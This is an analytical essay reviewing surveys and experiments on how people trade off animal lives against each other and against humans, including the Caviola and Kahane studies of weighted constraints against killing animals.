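No published experiment appears to have offered people the barn choice between one horse and several chickens, and experiments with unequal numbers of any two animal species are hard to find. The boat study included a choice between one dog and one pig, but only as a control question, and its preference scores come entirely from the choices involving humans.

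The closest evidence is a ranking described in Herzog (2022), *Do kids and adults value animal lives differently*. Adults and children put species, from people down to worms, in the order in which they would give them a lifesaving drug. This ranking shows which animal people would save first when there is one of each, but not whether they would save five lower-ranked animals over one higher-ranked animal, which is what the neighbour in the barn needs to know.

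Conservationists have to weigh unequal numbers of animals when they cull a common species to protect a rare one. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* examines such choices using a trolley problem with different species on the tracks. It notes that a consequentialist could consider harming one highly valued animal equivalent to harming many less valued ones, if such values can be added up. The thought experiment is meant to sort out moral positions and does not measure public opinion.

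The remaining option is to compare animals indirectly, by how each is valued against humans, and the boat study allows a rough attempt. Children on average treated one dog as about equal to one person. They preferred one person to one pig, but most of them preferred ten pigs to one person. If these preferences are consistent, a typical child would value one dog at between one and ten pigs. The method fails for adults, because most of them preferred one person to even a hundred of either animal, and the study offered no larger number.

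### Asking for the number outright

The blogger Scott Alexander let people name any number they liked. He was interested in what to eat. One cow provides far more meat than one chicken, so a person who switches from chicken to beef kills fewer animals, but the switch is an improvement only if a cow is not worth too many chickens. In Slate Star Codex's *Cortical Neuron Number Matches Intuitive Perceptions Of Moral Value Across Animals* (2019), he reported asking 50 people, recruited through his Tumblr page, roughly how many animals of each kind were equal in moral value to one adult human. The median answer was 500 for chickens, 50 for cows and 35 for pigs.

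These respondents were unusual in that 42 per cent called themselves vegetarian and 80 per cent knew of campaigns to eat beef instead of chicken for moral reasons. A commenter on the blog, called Tibbar, repeated the survey with 263 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The medians were 25 chickens, 3 cows and 5 pigs. Tibbar's typical respondent therefore valued a chicken twenty times as highly, relative to a person, as Alexander's did.

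Some of the answers to Tibbar's survey were probably careless. Respondents were paid three cents a survey, or about $1.20 an hour, and the fastest way to finish was to type "1" in every box. Twelve per cent of them gave every species the same number. When Tibbar kept only the half of the responses in which the numbers varied most, the medians rose to 200 chickens, 20 cows and 50 pigs, much closer to Alexander's. But this filter also discards anyone who sincerely thinks all animals are equal.

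To find out why the two surveys disagreed, Rethink Priorities put the question to 526 Americans on Mechanical Turk, this time paying about eight dollars an hour. Its report, *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, describes several changes to the survey. In early tests, some people had answered "none". Taken literally, that would make an animal infinitely more valuable than a human, but they had probably meant that no animal is a human's equal. The team therefore replaced Alexander's "About how many" with "What number of". They also shuffled the order of the species, asked how many humans equal one human, and dropped anyone who did not answer 1.

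Alexander had wanted answers only from people who thought an animal's value could in principle be compared with a human's. If they thought a particular species was an exception, they could leave the box blank or type 99999. Rethink Priorities let everyone answer, and told those who thought no number of a given animal would ever equal a person to write "NO NUMBER".

The median for chickens in the new survey is 1,000 if these refusals count as higher than any number, but 50 if they are left out. The same data can therefore resemble either Alexander's figures or Tibbar's, which probably explains much of the disagreement between them. Rethink Priorities is not certain of this, because Tibbar gave people no way to refuse and nobody knows what those who would have refused typed instead.

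Both ways of handling refusals have problems. Suppose 95 per cent of people think that no number of lobsters equals a human. If they are left out, the median for lobsters comes only from the 5 per cent who value lobsters most, yet it is compared with a median for chimpanzees that comes from nearly everyone. Counting the refusals avoids this, but once more than half the sample refuses, the median answer is itself a refusal. The organisation describes the write-up as a blog post, produced quickly and without its usual checks.

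Alexander noticed that his medians tracked the number of neurons in each animal's cerebral cortex. By his estimates, 53 cows have as many cortical neurons as one person, and his respondents' median was 50. He thought this made their intuitions somewhat more credible, but later marked the post as partially retracted. When Rethink Priorities replaced the medians with a plain ranking from 1 to 6, the correlation with neurons was just as high. So the correlation shows that people put the six animals in roughly the order of their neuron counts, but it is little help in deciding whether 50 or 500 is the right number.

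### Chickens per cow

Each survey implies an exchange rate between animals. In Alexander's survey, 500 chickens or 50 cows equal one person, so 10 chickens equal one cow. Tibbar's medians of 25 and 3 give about 8 chickens to a cow, which is close even though the surveys differ twentyfold on how many chickens equal one person. The surveys differ more on pigs. A pig equals 14 chickens in Alexander's survey and 5 in Tibbar's, so it is worth more than a cow in the first and less in the second. The other ways of calculating the medians widen the spread.

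| Survey | Chickens per human | Cows per human | Pigs per human | Chickens per cow | Chickens per pig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, original figures | 500 | 50 | 35 | 10 | 14 |
| Alexander, without refusals | 178 | 45 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Tibbar, original figures | 25 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Tibbar, recalculation by Rethink Priorities | 40 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Rethink Priorities, with refusals | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
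| Rethink Priorities, without refusals | 50 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

The number of chickens per human varies by a factor of 40, and chickens per cow by a factor of 5. As with the welfare ranges, much of the disagreement about humans cancels out when comparing two animals.

It would be a mistake, though, to conclude that the typical person thinks a cow is worth 10 chickens. The ratio of two medians is not the median of people's own ratios. Imagine a survey with three respondents:

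- Ann says that 10 chickens or 10 cows equal a person.
- Ben says 500 of either.
- Cara says 1,000 chickens or 50 cows.

The medians are 500 chickens and 50 cows, the same as in Alexander's survey, and dividing one by the other gives 10 chickens to a cow. None of the three people holds that ratio. Ann and Ben value a chicken and a cow equally, and Cara thinks a cow is worth 20 chickens, so the median of their own ratios is 1.

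Something similar may well have happened in the real surveys. In the largest one, between 14 and 33 per cent of respondents, depending on the species, said one animal was equal to one human. For anyone who said this about both chickens and cows, the implied rate is one chicken to one cow. The implied rate is higher among people who value animals less.

| Position in the Rethink Priorities sample | Chickens per human | Cows per human | Chickens per cow |
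|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20th percentile | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 30th percentile | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 40th percentile | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 50th percentile | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| 60th percentile | 10,000 | 300 | 33 |

Even these rows do not describe individuals, because the person at the 40th percentile for chickens may not be the person at the 40th percentile for cows. Finding individual rates would require calculating each respondent's ratio from the raw answers. By the 70th percentile no ratio can be calculated, because the answer for chickens is "no number". People who refuse to give a number for both animals have no implied rate, though they might have a clear opinion about one cow and three chickens.

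Nobody has tested whether people's trade-offs between animals and humans can be used to work out their trade-offs between two animals. Rethink Priorities notes that a person who equates 5 pigs with a human, and 10 cows with a human, may not agree that 5 pigs equal 10 cows. When one side of the comparison is a human, people may think mainly about how special humans are and pay little attention to the difference between a pig and a cow.

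The order of the animals seems more reliable than the numbers. Tibbar counted how many responses fitted each possible ranking of the seven species (humans included), and chickens and lobsters were the bottom two in all of the 30 most common rankings. A neighbour with ordinary opinions would therefore probably put one horse before one chicken, although no survey included horses. If people value horses about as much as cows, they would choose one horse over five chickens at five of the six rates in the first table, and the five chickens at the rate of 4. They would choose 25 chickens over the horse at all six rates.

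Most of these rates are also higher than the welfare estimates suggest. Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges put a pig at about one and a half chickens, while the surveys put it at anywhere from 5 to 20. These figures need not conflict, because people asked for an animal's "moral value" may also consider its lifespan, its status or how much they like it.

### Whether people have a rate at all

People don't seem to have a fixed exchange rate between animals and humans, because their answers change with how the question is asked. At least a fifth of the respondents in the Rethink Priorities survey said that one pig was equal in moral value to one human. Someone who believes this should have no preference between saving a drowning pig and saving a drowning human, yet in the boat study only 3 per cent of adults saved the pig and 4 per cent couldn't decide. Likewise, about half of the survey's respondents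 thought that 50 pigs or fewer would equal a person, but most adults in the boat study let a hundred pigs drown to save one person.

Both samples were Americans on Mechanical Turk, but they were different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind between an abstract question and a concrete one. Rethink Priorities did predict that people would value animals less if they had to choose whom to save. It is much harder to let a person drown, even an imaginary one, than to say that a pig is a human's equal.

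What people eat raises the same doubt. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post pointed out that the median answer for chickens was 1,000, and that an average American eats more than that in a lifetime. Taken literally, this implies that the chickens a typical respondent eats matter morally at least as much as one human being. The researchers replied that in this survey, as in others, most people say they care about animals and eat them anyway. That is fair, but it means the answers are a poor guide to what people will do.

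Refusals to trade are hard to interpret. Depending on the species, 18 to 32 per cent of respondents said that no number of the animals would equal one person. Some may think the animals have no value, others may give humans strict priority, and others may dislike the question. People also refuse trades that don't involve animals. In a survey for the charity evaluator GiveWell, people in two countries chose between saving lives and giving families cash, and 46 per cent picked the same option however the amounts changed. In Ghana, 52 per cent always preferred to save a child's life.

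Refusing to trade also doesn't imply contempt for animals. Regan, who argued that animals have rights, imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that could hold only four of them. He thought the dog should go overboard and, as Herzog recounts, that it would not be wrong to throw out a million dogs to save the four people. An exchange-rate survey would record the same answer, "no number", for Regan and for someone who cares nothing for dogs.

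People also seem to respond weakly to numbers, even when they are willing to choose. In the boat study, raising the number of dogs from one to a hundred lowered the share of adults who saved the human only from 85 to 61 per cent. Many of these adults must have given the same answer at both numbers. Three different attitudes would produce that pattern:

- a rate above 100, so that the person would switch if there were, say, 500 dogs
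- strict priority for humans
- little attention to the number, with "a person or some dogs" settling the matter

The first two are moral positions, while the third is closer to a failure to take in the question and fits the finding that feelings hardly grow with the number of lives at stake. A researcher could separate them by multiplying both sides, for example by asking about one human and 100 dogs and then about 10 humans and 1,000 dogs. Someone with a steady exchange rate would give the same answer to both. To tell a high rate from strict priority, the researcher would have to keep raising the number of dogs while holding the humans at one. It would also help to show different numbers to different people, because participants in the boat study saw every number, which gave them a reason to notice the differences.

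Letting people choose their own number does not solve this. The highest answers in the Rethink Priorities survey ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴⁶ animals, depending on the species, and nobody can picture that many. More ordinary answers are suspect too. With refusals included, the medians were round numbers, 1,000 for both chickens and lobsters and 50 for both cows and pigs. Many respondents may have used "1,000" to mean little more than "a great many".

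Children in the boat study paid more attention to number when the animals were pigs. Most saved one person over one pig, but most also saved ten pigs over one person. Adults can tell 1 from 100 better than six-year-olds can, so their steadiness looks more like a settled belief that humans come first than a failure to grasp the numbers. That belief would explain little about a choice between a horse and hens, where no human is in danger. Nobody seems to have tested whether adults would pay more attention to numbers in that case.

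Wording and instructions can also change people's answers. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave half of their participants dilemmas worded in terms of killing and the other half dilemmas worded in terms of saving. The outcomes were identical, but the wording strongly influenced what people chose. In an experiment by Caviola and Capraro, which Herzog also describes, people had to save either a human or a very bright chimpanzee. Those told to rely on reason chose the human more often than those told to follow their feelings. In a second experiment, participants divided $100 between a charity for humans and one for animals, and the reasoning group again gave more to the humans.

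## Refusing to kill an animal to save more animals

A neighbour who won't drive a safe horse into the fire to save five chickens may simply think it is wrong to kill one animal to save others. If so, she would also refuse to kill one hen to save five horses, and neither refusal would show which species she values more.

### How a constraint can pass for a ranking

Two numbers could lie behind her refusal. One is her exchange rate between hens and horses. The other is the strength of her constraint, expressed as how many times larger than the loss the gain has to be before she will kill. Multiplying the two gives the number of hens for which she would sacrifice the horse. For three invented people, the result is the same:

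| | Hens worth one horse | Gain needed per unit of loss | Hens that justify killing one horse | Horses that justify killing one hen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks horses far above hens, no constraint | 25 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Values both equally, strong constraint | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Some of each | 5 | 5 | 25 | 1 |

All three refuse to kill the horse to save five hens, so a researcher who asked only that question could not tell them apart. But in a rescue choice, the first person would save the horse, the second would save the hens, and the third would have no preference. Asking whether they would kill one hen to save five horses also distinguishes the second person, who is the only one to refuse. When people would never kill, whatever the number, a researcher cannot learn their exchange rate from their refusals.

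Researchers can study the constraint against killing by itself if they put the same species on both sides of the choice. Whatever a pig's life is worth, 100 pigs are worth more than ten, so a ranking of species can't explain why someone refuses to kill ten pigs to save 100 others.

### Nozick's slogan

Many philosophers have doubted that people object to killing one animal to save more animals. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered, but did not endorse, the position "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people have rights that forbid killing one person to save several, while animals have only interests, which everyone should promote as far as possible, even by sacrificing some animals for others. Nozick used "utilitarianism" loosely. As Kahane and Caviola (2022) point out in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, he meant only the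 readiness to sacrifice some for the greater good, without the utilitarian's impartiality between humans and animals.

Others found it plausible. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to make trolley problems famous, thought it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five, because animals have no claim against being killed. McMahan also distinguishes a morality of respect, which protects autonomous, rational beings, from a morality of interests for the rest.

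In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Kagan imagines five rabbits that someone can save only by killing a sixth. He suspects that most people would regret the sixth rabbit's death but comfortably judge the killing right, although most of them reject killing one human to save five. Kagan later rejects this hybrid view, which permits such killing among animals but not among humans. Here he claims only that it captures how a great many people think.

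If he is right about that, we can learn much more from the neighbour's refusal. Someone who thinks about animals only in terms of the total good has no rule against killing one to save others, so if she won't kill the horse to save five hens, she must value the horse more than all five hens together.

Common practice seems to support the hybrid view. The philosophers David Killoren and Robert Streiffer note that most people accept well-run zoos but would be appalled at a zoo for happy humans. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, called weighing harms against benefits the "cornerstone" of the rules on animal research. But these practices mostly benefit people, so someone could accept them and still believe that animals have rights, provided human interests can override those rights. Cases like Thomson's chickens and Kagan's rabbits are a better test, because every life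 at stake belongs to the same species.

### Killing ten to save a hundred

Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, ran that test in ten studies with 4,662 participants. In the main dilemma, a rare virus is about to kill 100 pigs. Researchers can find a vaccine only by infecting ten healthy pigs, which will die and would otherwise have lived. Each of the 905 Americans in the final sample read the story about one of six species (pigs, humans, pandas, dogs, squirrels or chimpanzees). They rated killing the ten on a scale from 1 ("absolutely morally wrong") through 4 ("neither right nor wrong") to 7 ("absolutely morally right"). They then gave the smallest number that would have to be saved to make killing ten right, or answered that it never would be.

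| Species | Average rating | "Never right" | Average number to be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 201 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 64 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 60 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 59 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 53 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 51 |

(The chimpanzee rating is probably a misprint. It repeats the dogs' average and spread exactly, while the paper's own effect sizes place chimpanzees between squirrels and pigs.)

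People were far more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, as the hybrid view predicts. But the hybrid view also predicts ratings close to 7 for every animal, and the average rating for pigs was only a little above the midpoint. It also implies that killing ten pigs is right if it saves eleven, but a quarter of participants would not kill ten pigs no matter how many others it saved. Those who named a number wanted about 51 pigs saved, or five for each one killed.

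Kahane and Caviola's averages, in the last column, leave out everyone who answered "never". The human figure of 201 therefore comes from only about a third of those asked, roughly 50 people, who were the most open to sacrificing anybody. The pig figure comes from three quarters. The researchers also limited extreme answers before averaging. The medians are closer, at 100 humans and 50 pigs, and "100" may have been a popular answer because the story had just mentioned it. The shares answering "never" are better evidence of the gap between humans and pigs, since they cover everyone.

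A person might value a hen and a horse equally but want 5.1 lives saved for each one she takes, which is the average figure for pigs. She would carry five hens out of a fire before one horse, but she would refuse to kill one horse to save five hens. A constraint of this ordinary strength is therefore enough to explain the neighbour's refusal.

A study with zebras offers different evidence for a constraint against killing one animal to save more. Its 400 participants each judged one of two classic trolley cases, with either zebras or humans as the victims. In one case, a person pulls a switch so that a trolley kills one individual instead of five. In the other, he pushes one individual off a footbridge to stop the trolley from killing five.

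| | Switch | Push | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One zebra for five | 5.03 | 3.95 | 1.08 |
| One human for five | 4.19 | 2.86 | 1.33 |

The same number of zebras live and die in both cases, so someone who cared only about the total should rate the two cases the same. Participants rated the push more than a point lower, almost as large a difference as for humans. Some may have doubted that anyone could push a zebra off a bridge, or imagined that the fall would add to its suffering. But doubts about whether a push would work also apply to the human case, where philosophers usually interpret the lower rating as a sign of a constraint.

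Affection for the animals seems to matter less than one might expect. In another of the ten studies, people considered infecting one dog to save five. They rated this 4.22 when all six dogs were their own and 4.55 when they were unfamiliar dogs in a distant country, a difference small enough to be chance. But they expected harming their own dog to be considerably more unpleasant, rating it 7.60 on a nine-point scale, against 6.41 for the unfamiliar dog. Owners love the five dogs in danger as well as the one they would infect, so the result doesn't show that affection has no effect when an owner loves only the potential victim, as when sacrificing her horse would save somebody else's hens.

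### Separating reluctance to harm from concern for numbers

People might be more willing to sacrifice pigs than humans because they are less reluctant to kill a pig, or because they care more about maximising the number of survivors when the survivors are pigs. The second explanation would fit the hybrid view better. Responses to an ordinary dilemma can't separate the two explanations, because each response is a single verdict that depends on the balance between reluctance to kill and concern for numbers.

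Caviola and colleagues separated concern for numbers from objection to killing using process dissociation, which the psychologist Larry Jacoby developed for memory research and Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski later adapted to moral dilemmas. The method adds cases in which killing ends more lives than it saves, such as killing five to save one. Someone who cares about numbers should object to those killings but accept the ones that save more lives, while someone who objects to killing as such should object to both.

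The calculation needs two rates for each person. One is how often she rejects harm when it does not maximise the lives saved, and the other is how often she rejects it when it does. Two scores follow:

- U = (rate of rejection when harm does not maximise lives saved) − (rate of rejection when it does)
- D = (rate of rejection when harm does maximise lives saved) ÷ (1 − U)

U stands for the utilitarian inclination and D for the deontological one. The formulas come from a simple model in which a person bases a fraction U of her answers on the number of lives saved or lost. In the remaining 1 − U, she ignores numbers and rejects harm with probability D. When killing saves more lives, she rejects it only in the answers that ignore numbers, so her rate of rejection is (1 − U) × D. When killing leads to a net loss of lives, she also rejects it in all the answers based on numbers, and the rate rises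 to U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives U, and dividing the first rate by 1 − U gives D.

An invented example shows how the scores can come apart.

| | Rejects harm that does not maximise lives | Rejects harm that does | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human victims | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75 |
| Animal victims | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 0.50 |

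These people reject harm to animals less often in both kinds of case. Concern for numbers, U, is 0.4 for both, so it cannot explain the difference. The difference comes entirely from D, the reluctance to harm regardless of numbers.

The real study recruited 124 people, of whom 113 passed the attention checks. Each judged ten dilemmas, all about humans or all about pigs. Since almost everyone would condemn killing five to save one, the researchers added selfish temptations to those cases, such as a chance to win money. They also converted the seven-point ratings into rejection rates, with 1 counting as 100 per cent, 4 as 50 per cent and 7 as 0 per cent.

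D was much higher for humans than for pigs, by 1.15 standard deviations. U was somewhat higher for pigs, by 0.44 standard deviations, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Running the published average ratings through the formulas gives a rough idea of the size of the scores. D comes out at about 0.85 for humans and 0.57 for pigs, and U at about a quarter for humans and a third for pigs. (The researchers calculated scores for each person before averaging, so their own figures would differ a little.)

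Kahane and Caviola conclude that people are more willing to sacrifice animals because their reluctance is weaker, not because they are more concerned about the outcome. The evidence for weaker reluctance is good, but the data don't rule out greater concern for the outcome. A study of 113 people can easily miss a moderate difference, and the difference this one found was in the direction the hybrid view predicts. A larger study might show that both play a part.

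The temptations create another problem because a person who thinks pigs are worth almost nothing would accept both killing five of them for money and killing one to save five. She would have a low D even if she had never thought about constraints. But she would also have a low U, because the numbers make no difference to her verdicts. Since U was no lower for pigs than for humans, indifference to pigs is unlikely to be the main explanation.

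### Pigs for people, people for pigs

In most of the ten studies, the victims and the survivors belonged to the same species. One study also mixed species, asking 142 people whether it would be right to kill ten humans or ten pigs to save 100 humans or 100 pigs, in each of the four combinations.

| Kill ten | Save 100 | Right | Wrong whatever the number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
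| Humans | Humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Pigs | Pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Pigs | Humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |

(For the last combination, Kahane and Caviola give 83.8 per cent instead of 85.9, which looks like a copying error.)

When the victims were pigs, it hardly mattered who benefited. About 80 per cent of people approved of killing pigs to save other pigs, and approval rose by less than six percentage points when the 100 in danger were humans instead. When the victims were humans, approval rose from 4 per cent if the killing saved pigs to 51 per cent if it saved other humans. Caviola and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the constraint against killing gives way once the benefit passes a threshold. For most people, the threshold for pigs is low enough that saving 100 of anything passes it, while the threshold for humans is passed, if at all, only by a very large benefit.

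The explanation assumes that people add up the value on each side using a common scale and compare it with the threshold. The researchers doubt that anyone calculates so precisely, and they suggest testing the explanation with a harder choice, whether to kill 55 pigs to save 50 pigs and two humans. Nobody in the ten studies faced a choice like that, or a choice between two animal species, such as killing a horse to save hens.

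Because each person answered all four questions, we can learn more about individuals from this study than from the vaccine study. At least 29 per cent of participants must have approved of sacrificing pigs for pigs but not humans for humans. As many as half may have approved of both. So the difference between species appears to come from a sizeable minority who judged pigs and humans differently, while many others applied the same rule to both.

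The wording probably made participants more permissive. The questions gave no background story, and Caviola and colleagues admit that participants may not have realised that the ten would otherwise have survived. If the ten were going to die anyway, killing them to save 100 is much easier to defend. Killing humans to save humans got an average rating of 4.12 in these questions and 2.85 in the vaccine dilemma.

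### Chairs, paintings and a campaign at Oxford

In another study, 557 participants each considered either humans (adults and children), animals (dogs and pigs) or objects (paintings and chairs), and judged whether it was right to kill or destroy ten to save 100 of the same kind. The average ratings were 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals and 5.83 for objects. They also rated several statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

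| Statement | Human | Pig | Chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable to own one | 1.43 | 5.76 | 6.47 |
| It is acceptable to kill or destroy one out of strong personal preference | 1.56 | 3.16 | 4.95 |
| Another could easily replace it | 1.75 | 4.46 | 5.98 |
| One is less valuable than two | 2.35 | 4.48 | 5.36 |

Pigs fell between people and chairs on every item. They came close to chairs on ownership but not on killing for personal preference, so participants did not see them simply as property. The last row may help explain why U was somewhat higher for pigs than for humans in the process-dissociation study. Many people deny that one human is less valuable than two, and someone who dislikes comparing human lives at all has less reason to maximise the number saved.

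The rating for objects complicates the researchers' argument. Destroying ten chairs to save 100 doesn't wrong the chairs, yet 155 of the 177 people in that group gave a rating below 7. Some may have felt that destroying things is a little wrong whatever the reason. In an earlier study by Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, people said that breaking one object to save several broke a rule, though they did not think it wrong overall. Others may avoid the ends of rating scales. Either way, people gave an average of about 5.8 when hardly any constraint applied, which makes 5.8 a fairer benchmark for the animals than 7. Against that benchmark, the constraint protecting dogs and pigs is about half as large as it appears when measured from 7, but animals still scored more than a point below objects.

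All of this evidence comes from imaginary cases that people judged online. To test whether the difference also appeared in behaviour, the researchers told students at the University of Oxford that a university laboratory was planning experiments on 50 young pigs. The experiments would be painful but cause no lasting harm, and the results would help thousands of sick pigs. Other students read a version in which human infants replaced the pigs in both roles. The students could support a group campaigning against the research by writing arguments for the group to use or by donating part of their £3 payment. The laboratory's plan and the group were fictional, as the researchers explained afterwards.

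Of the 200 students in the final sample, those who read about infants gave 52 pence on average and 38 per cent of them wrote arguments, compared with 21 pence and 19 per cent for those who read about pigs. So the gap between humans and animals appears when people spend their own time and money. The students who helped the pigs may not have been acting on a constraint, since some may have doubted that the research would help thousands of pigs. The experiments also involved temporary pain and no deaths, so the results are weak evidence about killing.

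Imaginary cases may also make people look more reluctant than they are. In a 2018 experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, which Caviola and colleagues describe, participants faced two cages of mice. Five mice in one cage would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to redirect it to a single mouse in the other. In the laboratory, 84 per cent pressed the button, but only 66 per cent of people who just read about the situation said they would. This suggests treating the exact ratings with caution. It isn't evidence that constraints on killing animals disappear in practice, because nobody had to touch a mouse and most people accept redirecting a threat even among humans.

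### Whether constraints weaken by degrees

Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people are "deontological all the way down". On the view they call multi-level weighted deontology, every kind of being has some protection against being killed for the greater good, but beings with lower moral status have less protection. Kagan, who is not a deontologist, recommends that deontologists adopt a similar view. Animals would have rights that a large enough benefit could outweigh, and the lower a being's status, the smaller the benefit needed.

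The simpler view that the same constraint on killing applies to every species doesn't fit people's judgments, whether the constraint requires a fixed amount of good or a fixed ratio of lives saved to lives taken. Most people think a human life is worth more than a pig's, so if a fixed amount of good were enough, saving 100 humans should reach it more easily than saving 100 pigs. People should then be readier to sacrifice humans for humans than pigs for pigs, but Kahane and Caviola point out that they are much less ready. The ratio also differs between species. Participants who named a number wanted about 20 humans saved for each human killed, and about five pigs saved for each pig killed.

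The case against the hybrid view is weaker, because the evidence supports one of its two predictions. Kagan thought most people would judge it right to kill one rabbit to save five, and in the cross-species study 80 per cent approved of killing ten pigs to save 100. He may well be right about people's verdict, at least when the benefit is large. But the hybrid view also implies that killing an animal to save a greater number raises no moral objection of its own. The low rating for pushing a zebra and the demand for 50 pigs instead of 11 both suggest that most people feel such an objection.

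An average can also hide disagreement. If 64 per cent of people had no constraint and rated the pig sacrifice 7, while 36 per cent were absolutists and rated it 1, the average would be 4.84, almost exactly the real figure, yet nobody would hold the intermediate view it suggests. The actual answers are less polarised than that. Such a split would give a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with 1.7 in the study, and Caviola and colleagues say that only a small minority showed no constraint against harming animals. But a less extreme split remains possible. A quarter of participants would never sacrifice pigs, while others had quite low thresholds for doing so. The Oxford students who judged research on infants split into two groups, one finding it mostly justified and the other mostly unjustified. Kahane and Caviola accept that some people are absolutists and others close to utilitarian,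 and they call for research on how common the intermediate view is.

The ratings can be interpreted in more than one way. Most philosophers hold that an act is either wrong or not, so it's unclear what a rating of 4.85 out of 7 means. Kahane and Caviola take a rating to show how serious the wrong is, and therefore how strong the constraint is. But a participant might instead be reporting how sure she is. Someone who suspects that killing the ten pigs is right, but isn't certain, could choose 5 without believing in weak constraints. The shares answering "never" and the yes-or-no verdicts don't have this problem, and both also show a large gap between humans and animals. They are less helpful in showing that constraints weaken gradually from one animal to the next.

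Evidence for that gradual decline is thin. In the vaccine study, the only statistically reliable differences among the five animals were between pandas and pigs and between dogs and pigs. Both were small, at about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 between humans and pigs. The order of the animals also depended on the measure. People rated it more acceptable to sacrifice squirrels than pandas or dogs, yet more people said it was never right to sacrifice squirrels. Because each person judged only one species, the study cannot show that any individual protects dogs more strongly than pigs.

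The studies didn't include horses or hens, so there is no direct evidence about them. If horses resemble dogs in this respect and hens resemble pigs, the constraint against killing a horse would be only slightly stronger than the one against killing a hen. A person who firmly refused to kill one horse to save several hens, but readily killed one hen to save a horse, would then have to value the horse more, because such a small difference in constraints couldn't explain both answers.

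### What is left of the hybrid view

These findings do not refute Nozick's slogan as a moral theory. They remove one reason for believing it. McMahan holds that common moral intuitions deserve some trust unless something discredits them, and defenders of the hybrid view have often claimed that common opinion is on their side. Kahane and Caviola argue that whatever trust it deserves should go to weighted constraints instead. (Whether these intuitions deserve any trust depends partly on where they come from, and experiments that vary the victims' mental capacities bear on that.)

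Philosophers disagree about this too, so giving their trained intuitions more weight than the quick answers of people paid 50 cents to fill in a survey would not settle the question. Thomson saw no objection to killing the chicken. Nozick speculated that constraints are not absolute even for humans and may be weaker still for animals, which is close to what the survey participants seem to think.

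The hybrid view can also be defended without appealing to common opinion. Kant thought it wrong to sacrifice people because they are rational, and if hens and horses are not rational, that protection does not extend to them. Kagan objects that the capacities philosophers appeal to, such as autonomy, come in degrees, so weaker forms of them should bring weaker protections rather than none. Kahane and Caviola add that the Kantian argument is persuasive in large part because killing one person to save five feels wrong. If people have a weaker form of this feeling about pigs, the feeling may not be a response to something that only humans possess.

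The study of objects gives defenders of the hybrid view an answer to this. People were also slightly reluctant to destroy ten chairs to save 100, and nobody concludes that chairs have rights. People may learn this reluctance from dealing with one another and then extend it to anything they might break or kill. If so, the reluctance to kill pigs could be a stronger form of the same habit, and it wouldn't prove that pigs have a right to life.

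## Reasons for ranking species and whether they hold

People protect some species more than others, and most could say why. They might say that a horse is more intelligent than a hen, that it feels more, that it is almost part of the family, or that its species matters in itself. Experiments can show which of these reasons influence people's judgements, but not whether the reasons are good.

### How well an animal thinks and feels

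Caviola and colleagues invented a species to test how much a victim's mind matters by itself, without people's fondness for real animals affecting the answers. They told 625 Americans about the Atlans, who live on another planet. The descriptions varied in whether the Atlans had language, culture and long-term plans or acted purely on instinct, and in whether they could feel pleasure and pain or felt nothing. Participants then considered the vaccine dilemma, in which killing ten healthy Atlans would save 100 sick ones, and rated the killing on the same scale from 1 (wrong) to 7 (right).

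| | Instinct only | Language, culture and plans |
|---|---|---|
| Feel nothing | 4.44 | 3.95 |
| Feel pleasure and pain | 4.33 | 3.90 |

Intelligence lowered the rating by nearly half a point, a modest effect compared with the two-point gap between humans and pigs in the vaccine study. The capacity to suffer made no reliable difference. This surprised the researchers, because people in their other studies were more reluctant to harm victims they thought could suffer more. They suspect that their description didn't make clear how conscious the Atlans were.

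Two further experiments compared humans with animals that had greater mental capacities. In one, 233 people considered killing either ten chimpanzees or ten human patients with severe cognitive impairments, again to save 100 of the same kind. The text described the patients as less intelligent than chimpanzees, and participants agreed, rating the chimpanzees' mental abilities at 6.01 and the patients' at 3.74. They still thought it more wrong to kill the patients (3.47 against 4.43, where lower means more wrong). The later review by Kahane and Caviola gives the chimpanzees 6.72, which doesn't match the original paper. In the other experiment, 201 people considered either happy puppies or patients in a persistent vegetative state who would never feel anything again. Participants gave the patients more protection (3.10 against 3.80), although they reported a stronger aversion to harming the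 puppies.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that people give weight to being human, whatever the human can think or feel. The results rule out present mental capacity as the whole explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of species. A patient in a vegetative state had a life before the brain damage and may have left wishes about her treatment. Both groups of patients probably have families. Participants also rated the vegetative patients' capacity to suffer at 3.32 on average, where 1 meant none, so some seem to have doubted the story.

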